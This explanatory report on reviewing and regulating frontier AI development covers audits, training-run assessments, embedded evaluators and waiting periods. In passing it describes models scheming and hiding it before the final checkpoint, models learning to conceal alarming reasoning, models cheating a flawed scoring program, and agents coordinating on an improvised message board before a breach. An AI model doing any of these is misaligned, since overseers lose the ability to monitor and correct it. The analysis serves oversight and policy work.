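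The 737 MAX suggests one more rule. Boeing's early description of MCAS was roughly right at first, but became dangerously wrong when the software gained more authority. If an AI company has described what its agents can do, any later increase in their permissions, such as the ability to edit their own monitoring, should reopen the assessment that relied on that description. The company should also send the new description to everyone who relied on the old one, including whoever decides on safeguards and staff training.

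A rule that lets companies classify their own changes is easier to enforce when the regulator can limit or withdraw a licence, authorization or permission that the company depends on, as it can with nuclear operators, device manufacturers and banks. Frontier developers in the United States need no federal licence to train or release a model, so a company that deliberately misclassified its changes would risk only whatever penalty a new law set.

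Even an honest developer can sort only the changes it knows about, so these rules would miss accidents like the exposed reasoning at Anthropic and OpenAI. The FDA's approach comes closest to solving this, because a protocol can require the same checks every time, even when nobody suspects a fault. For example, before each training run, a developer could change only the reasoning text in a few sample answers and confirm that the reward stays the same.

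## Proposals for how far review should go, and first trials

Proposals for reviewing frontier models range from making companies publish more to banning the most capable systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has moved a long way towards the stricter end. In 2025 he asked for a national framework requiring leading companies to disclose their safety policies and their efforts to reduce risk, according to Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation*. By November 2026, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he wanted regulators to have the power to block a training run. People who favour a strict measure usually want the milder ones too, since an official who has to approve a training run will need the company's documents and probably an auditor's opinion of them.

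### Disclosure only

The argument for stopping at disclosure is that it costs little and nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. If companies publish their safety frameworks and test results, scientists, investors and rivals can look for mistakes in them, and officials don't have to decide which training methods are acceptable.

But readers can judge only what a company tells them. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot justify trust in frontier developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. In its February 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated AI research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and wrote that, on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. METR accepted the conclusion because of later evidence,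 including its own tests of the model.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that Anthropic at least gave METR an argument to criticise. That is a good reason to require disclosure, but few readers could have run METR's tests, so it does little to show that disclosure is enough.

### Regulating the company

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of individual models. The law would apply to companies based on criteria such as how much they spend on AI research, and would cover how each company operates as a whole. Officials would not have to decide whether a retrained model is "new" or "substantially modified". They could instead examine arrangements that change more slowly than the models do, such as who approves changes to reward code, who can stop a training run and how the company protects its checkpoints.

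METR has tried a voluntary version of this kind of review. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and it plans to repeat the exercise periodically, regardless of when models are released. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose.

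A company with sensible procedures can still make a bad change, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update that went through its normal launch process. Company-level rules can partly address this by requiring companies to examine certain kinds of change. But they would also not cover a small firm that fine-tunes a downloadable model for hacking. That gap is harder to fill, and the EU's one-third rule does not cover such a firm either.

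### Independent audits

Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors to use non-public information to check companies' claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. Companies already show sensitive records to financial auditors, who publish a conclusion but not the records.

Brundage and colleagues call their four grades of audit AI Assurance Levels. The first, AAL-1, matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as the baseline for frontier AI in general. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the company as a whole. The two higher levels are not yet feasible.

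The usual objection is that a company chooses and pays its auditor, so a strict auditor may lose the client. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting times for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, much as the FRONTIER Act would let the government revoke a private verifier's licence. These measures discourage leniency but don't help an honest auditor who arrives after training and sees only the finished model.

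### Auditing a training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine post-training itself. Apollo tests models for deception, and its main worry is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. A model might show signs of scheming partway through training, then learn to hide them before the final checkpoint. Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training, but thinks it likely enough to be worth checking.

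It describes three kinds of assessment:

- In a checkpoint test, the evaluator tests intermediate versions of the model. At its simplest, the evaluator sends a fixed set of tests, and the developer runs them and returns the results.
- In a data inspection, the evaluator reads the training examples, the scoring programs and the model's attempts at training tasks. This can show whether training actually rewarded the bad behaviour.
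- In a process review, the developer keeps a log of what its staff noticed during the run and what they changed in response, and the evaluator reads the log.

A regulator would probably learn the most about development changes from the log. Suppose engineers notice alarming statements in a model's reasoning and add training examples with nicer reasoning, then do the same each time the statements return. Each repair may be sensible, but after ten of them the model may only have learned to keep such statements out of its reasoning. Someone who reviewed the repairs one at a time might approve all ten and miss the pattern that the whole log would show. Apollo admits that nobody knows how many such repairs are too many.

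The main practical obstacle to review is protecting developers' secrets. Large collections of data are fairly easy to protect, because evaluators can work on the developer's computers and the developer can limit how much data leaves them. But an important algorithm may fit in a sentence, and these limits can't stop an evaluator from remembering it. Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave differently. Evaluators also need access to gain experience, but companies are reluctant to give access to people without experience.

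Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has a vested interest in the idea, but its point about timing is good. An assessor can study a training run while it continues, whereas tests of a finished model can delay its release.

### Examiners inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated practices "at the level of nuts and bolts", report incidents and help assess its training pipelines. Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom bank regulators keep inside the largest banks.

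An examiner who is always at the company can raise questions sooner than one who visits yearly. In late May 2026, for example, a team at OpenAI saw agents using an improvised message board. An examiner who read that team's messages might have asked about the board weeks before the breach of Hugging Face.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would still leave some unread. He is right that they could not audit everything, but they could briefly check each training change if there were few enough. If a developer made ten changes a week and each check took one person half a day, the checks would take five of the team's 30 person-days a week. At 100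 changes a week, they would take 50 person-days, and the team would fall behind.

The bank comparison has another weakness. Bank examiners work for the state and a bank cannot make them leave, whereas evaluators work at AI companies by agreement, under a contract. A law could make access compulsory, which is what Amodei now wants.

### Risk assessment before training and internal use

A rule could also require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a model or using one internally. According to its *Updates* page, METR argued in January 2025 that testing before public release was not enough, and its later work supports the argument. When METR investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026, it learned of three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Staff used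 models like these while the public could not, and a rule tied to release would not have covered that use.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory assessments but doubts that anyone can write a requirement that companies could not game. He notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and fears that companies will write one document for the law and another that they actually follow. He therefore wants independent auditors to check the reports.

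An assessment at the start of training has to be partly a guess, because the model does not exist yet and cannot be tested. The assessment could still specify which monitors will run, who can access the weights, and what result would make the company stop, since none of these requires a prediction. At the start of internal use, the company can test the model and replace its guesses with measurements.

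### Approval before training

The 2023 proposals to license frontier developers would have gone further and required consent. The best argument for approval before training is that a model can do harm or be stolen before its release. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release, so the power to block a release would not have helped.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, think that judging models case by case is bound to fail. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model may become, so companies would continue dangerous work with official approval.

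The experiments on auditing strongly support this objection. But if officials don't block the run, the company decides, and it can't predict the result either. Officials could also consent in stages, allowing training up to a checkpoint, requiring tests there, and letting the run continue only if the results stayed within agreed limits. This replaces one big prediction with several smaller ones, although it still fails if the model hides what it can do.

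### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until the country has comprehensive federal rules. Common Dreams quotes Sanders comparing the situation to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. The argument for a ban is that not building such AI is the only safe decision if a mistake could be irreversible and no reviewer can reliably recognise a safe model.

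Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. The ban would also be hard to apply, because AI already outperforms people at many intellectual tasks and does badly at some others. Officials would need a test of when a system surpasses humans in general, and they would face much the same measurement problem as the reviewers the ban is meant to replace.

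Mowshowitz replies that the United States has a larger lead over China than Amodei suggests, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Such a pause would remove Amodei's worry about authoritarian states but not his other two reasons.

### Amodei's five principles

The November essay combines several of these positions in an outline for a federal law. The technology news site Diario TI sets out its five principles:

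1. Companies would assess a frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security each time they start to train it or use it internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
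3. Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. A company would have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait.
5. An agency such as CAISI would set thresholds of capability. It could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed one without matching improvements in safety.

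Amodei's proposed law would cover only frontier AI companies. It would let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and complying with it would not protect a company from negligence suits. He prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but proposes no figures for those thresholds.

The second and fifth principles would give officials much more power than any American law in force. They would also apply directly to changes made during development, because an agency could stop a training run partway through. The outline does not specify how much evidence the agency would need, how quickly it would have to decide or how a company could appeal. The FRONTIER Act's emergency section covers all three in detail, but only for imminent catastrophes.

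### When a model helps to build its successor

The fourth principle is about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. METR's investigation at Anthropic suggests that this is already speeding up development. Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

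It is hard to say where self-improvement begins. Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, models have for years helped companies write code that filters data and make calculations on chips more efficient. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding, and that successor would do the same. He calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and thinks AI may soon be capable of it.

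The waiting period applies to any work that enhances future models, so the rule does not need to define full self-improvement. It does need to define the safety work that is exempt. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) describes this exemption as narrow. Suppose a new model finds a flaw in a scoring program that has let its successor cheat on coding tasks. Repairing the flaw makes the successor more honest and probably a better programmer, so the repair could count as safety work or as enhancement. Using the new model to grade answers or write training examples raises the same problem. A rule could require the company to record each such use and its purpose, and let an outside evaluator decide the doubtful cases.

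Other critics think the wait is much too short. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that progress could still accelerate dramatically. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström looks at the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself. If control is lost after six more generations of models, six such waits would gain 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 360 to 540 days.

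Even those figures overstate the lost progress, as Häggström says of his own, because they assume that a company makes no progress while it waits, when it can keep using its previous model. If the new model would speed up research by 20%, a company that waits 14 days loses only about two days of progress (14 − 14 ÷ 1.2), and one that waits 90 days loses 15.

The waiting period is therefore a weak way to slow AI down. It is more useful as time to examine a model before it shapes its successor. Six evaluators have about 480 hours between them in two working weeks, twice what the auditing team had in the UK AI Security Institute's exercise. That team still misjudged most of the models. A wait of 60 to 90 days would give evaluators time to follow up a suspicious result or repeat part of the training.

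### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article by a software developer, points out that Anthropic has just listed its shares in an $81 billion offering and can easily afford evaluators, government tests and a waiting period. A newcomer would have the same duties and much less money. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $50 billion a year, but 10% at one earning $500 million.

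Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but complains that Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, the company's own October draft, which would have let the government block models only when catastrophe was imminent. He predicts that the company will keep opposing strong laws. To test this, he suggests that someone write the bill that Amodei's essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

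Several parts of the outline would be odd choices for a company trying to capture its regulator. Amodei would leave companies open to lawsuits, let states go further than the federal law, exempt smaller companies and give officials power over Anthropic's own training runs. OpenAI's proposal of the same day relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and gives government no specific role. The outline's weak point is the agency, because the officials who set capability thresholds will depend on the leading companies for data and expert staff, and may come to see safety as those companies do. Publishing the thresholds and the reasons for each decision would make such a shift easier to notice.

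Bullock's evidence is about which measures Anthropic will support, not whether they would work. Congress could adopt all five principles over the company's objections, and those objections would not change how well the principles worked.

### How small changes add up

Several of these proposals depend on a trigger, and a badly designed trigger is easy to avoid. Suppose a regulator reviews any change that raises a model's measured risk by 10% or more, and a developer makes twenty changes that each raise it by 3%. None of them triggers a review, but together they raise the risk by 81% (1.03^20 ≈ 1.81). Engineers can do this without intending to, by making one modest improvement after another.

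The remedy is to compare each version with the last one that the regulator reviewed, instead of with the version immediately before it.

| Change | Rise over the previous version | Rise since the last review |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 3.0% |
| Second | 3% | 6.1% |
| Third | 3% | 9.3% |
| Fourth | 3% | 12.6% |

The fourth change now triggers a review. If the regulator lets the company continue, that version becomes the new baseline and the eighth change triggers the next review, so the twenty changes lead to five reviews. But each reviewer sees a rise of less than 13% and might reasonably accept it, so the rule also needs a limit on the total rise since a fixed early version. If the limit were a doubling, the 24th change would exceed it (1.03^24 ≈ 2.03).

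Comparing a model with an older version also makes the rise easier to measure. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts at hacking tasks, a change that increases this rate by a relative 3% raises it to 30.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, testers would need about 41,000 attempts by each version. After four such changes the rate is 33.8%, and testers would need about 2,400 attempts by each version to detect the difference from the original.

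The regulator should keep a separate baseline for each kind of danger. If a change raises a model's score for biological weapons by 12% and lowers its hacking score by 12%, an average of the two would not show the rise.

A trigger of this kind would also keep the work manageable. In the earlier example, five developers each made ten training changes a week, and reviewing every change in full would have kept about 214 reviews open at once. If each change raised the risk by 0.5%, the twentieth would take the total increase past 10%, and each developer would need a review every two weeks. About 11 reviews would then be open at any time ((2.5 ÷ 7) × 30), requiring about 21 people instead of nearly 430. Most changes probably raise the risk by less than 0.5%, or lower it.

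These calculations depend on a score, and some dangers don't have one. A numerical trigger therefore works best alongside a short list of changes that always require review, such as new reward code or any weakening of a monitor.

Amodei's waiting period has the same loophole, since it applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities". Epoch AI's leading capability score rises by about 1.6 points in 42 days, the time between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. If a wait began only when a model scored five points more than its predecessor, releases at that pace would never trigger one. If each model were instead compared with the last one that had to wait, every fourth release would trigger a wait, or one every 168 days. If progress were twice as fast, a wait would begin every 84 days, and 90-day waits would overlap slightly.

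Someone would also have to choose the score. OpenAI has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and Amodei welcomes it as a step towards a common measure of capability. Perplexity would be a poor measure of danger on its own, because a model can become malicious without getting better at predicting text.

### METR's access at Anthropic

Companies have begun to try one of these ideas without waiting for a law. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal tools similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as exceptions.

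Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the question really requires them. This exception could matter for reviewing changes because a new design might, for example, do more of its reasoning in activations that no monitor can read. METR has also separated the team from its other staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing.

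METR can publish its views on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that it defined in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval. In the lowest tier, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio does narrow investigations and needs approval to publish.

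These terms followed a dispute. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The day before the announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access.

Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially independent of it. METR is well placed to meet this requirement because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them, and a company that disliked a strict evaluator could choose a more lenient one next time.

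### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" as well. On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations. Depending on their task, they may have access to checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible, according to OpenAI's list, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz gives the details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

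| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One run only; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
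| Transluce | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests OpenAI uses in post-training | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027; cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training runs | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

The choice of subjects is encouraging because most of this work concerns training rather than the finished product. Apollo will receive intermediate checkpoints, training data and records of interventions in training, so it can try out much of what it proposed in July.

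OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

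Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. The assessors cannot read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Tomek Korbak worked with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach and was one of three safety employees OpenAI later fired. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he called the September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list.

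Narrow access may be enough to answer a technical question, such as whether a training run rewarded cheating, but it may not be enough to investigate an incident. An assessor who could speak only to approved staff might never have met the team that saw the agents' message board in May. Mowshowitz also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the main thing Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check.

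METR's position at Anthropic is probably close to AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues use. OpenAI's assessments are detailed in places, but each covers too little of the company to count as a review of the whole company.

### What outsiders have found so far

The clearest results come from short visits before these agreements. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research did similar work at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, and also found several new weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

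One or two people with good access can therefore find real faults in a few weeks. But the public learned little about the faults at OpenAI. The company received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

METR's investigation of the pace of progress at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, produced a finding that outsiders could not have made alone. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its document on Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate, on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, was 1.9 times, because it included newer models that the company had not released. (The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are compatible.)

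Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. He also says the investigation was separate from the embedded evaluators but shows why they are a good idea. A year earlier, METR had judged Anthropic's redactions to another risk report justified on balance.

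McCandlish's reason is serious, but it means the public gets the least evidence about the changes that speed up development most. A public agency with confidential access could read what Anthropic removed and check METR's conclusion without revealing the methods to rivals.

The report may also have consequences under Anthropic's own rules. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it shows that the company has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands under that policy. If Cotra is right, an outsider noticed the crossing before the company announced it, as embedded evaluators are meant to do.

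The newer arrangements have had little time to produce results. METR's public list of its work, which runs to 5 November, includes nothing labelled as coming from the embedded team. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI will last until at least late December, and Apollo's four months until about mid-March. No evaluator's finding is yet publicly known to have led a company to stop or repeat a training run.

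### Anthropic's 14 days

Anthropic is also trying a waiting period on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It can use the model for security and alignment work as soon as it approves the model for internal use, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and admits it is much shorter than the one he proposes for the law.

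He also announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original date and will not see the new one. The same article concedes that Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, about a delay of more than a month, so the company probably did postpone something.

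The 14-day wait is harder to verify, because Anthropic decides which work counts as capabilities research, and Amodei has not said that anyone will check the wait or publish a record of it. As Tech Trenches notes, Amodei writes in the same essay that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

METR's staff are already in the building, so checking would not be difficult. Anthropic could log every job that used the new model during the wait, including the team and the purpose. METR's staff could then read a sample and publish how many jobs they thought broke the rule. Amodei announced the experiment on 30 November, so even a wait that began that day would not end until 14 December.
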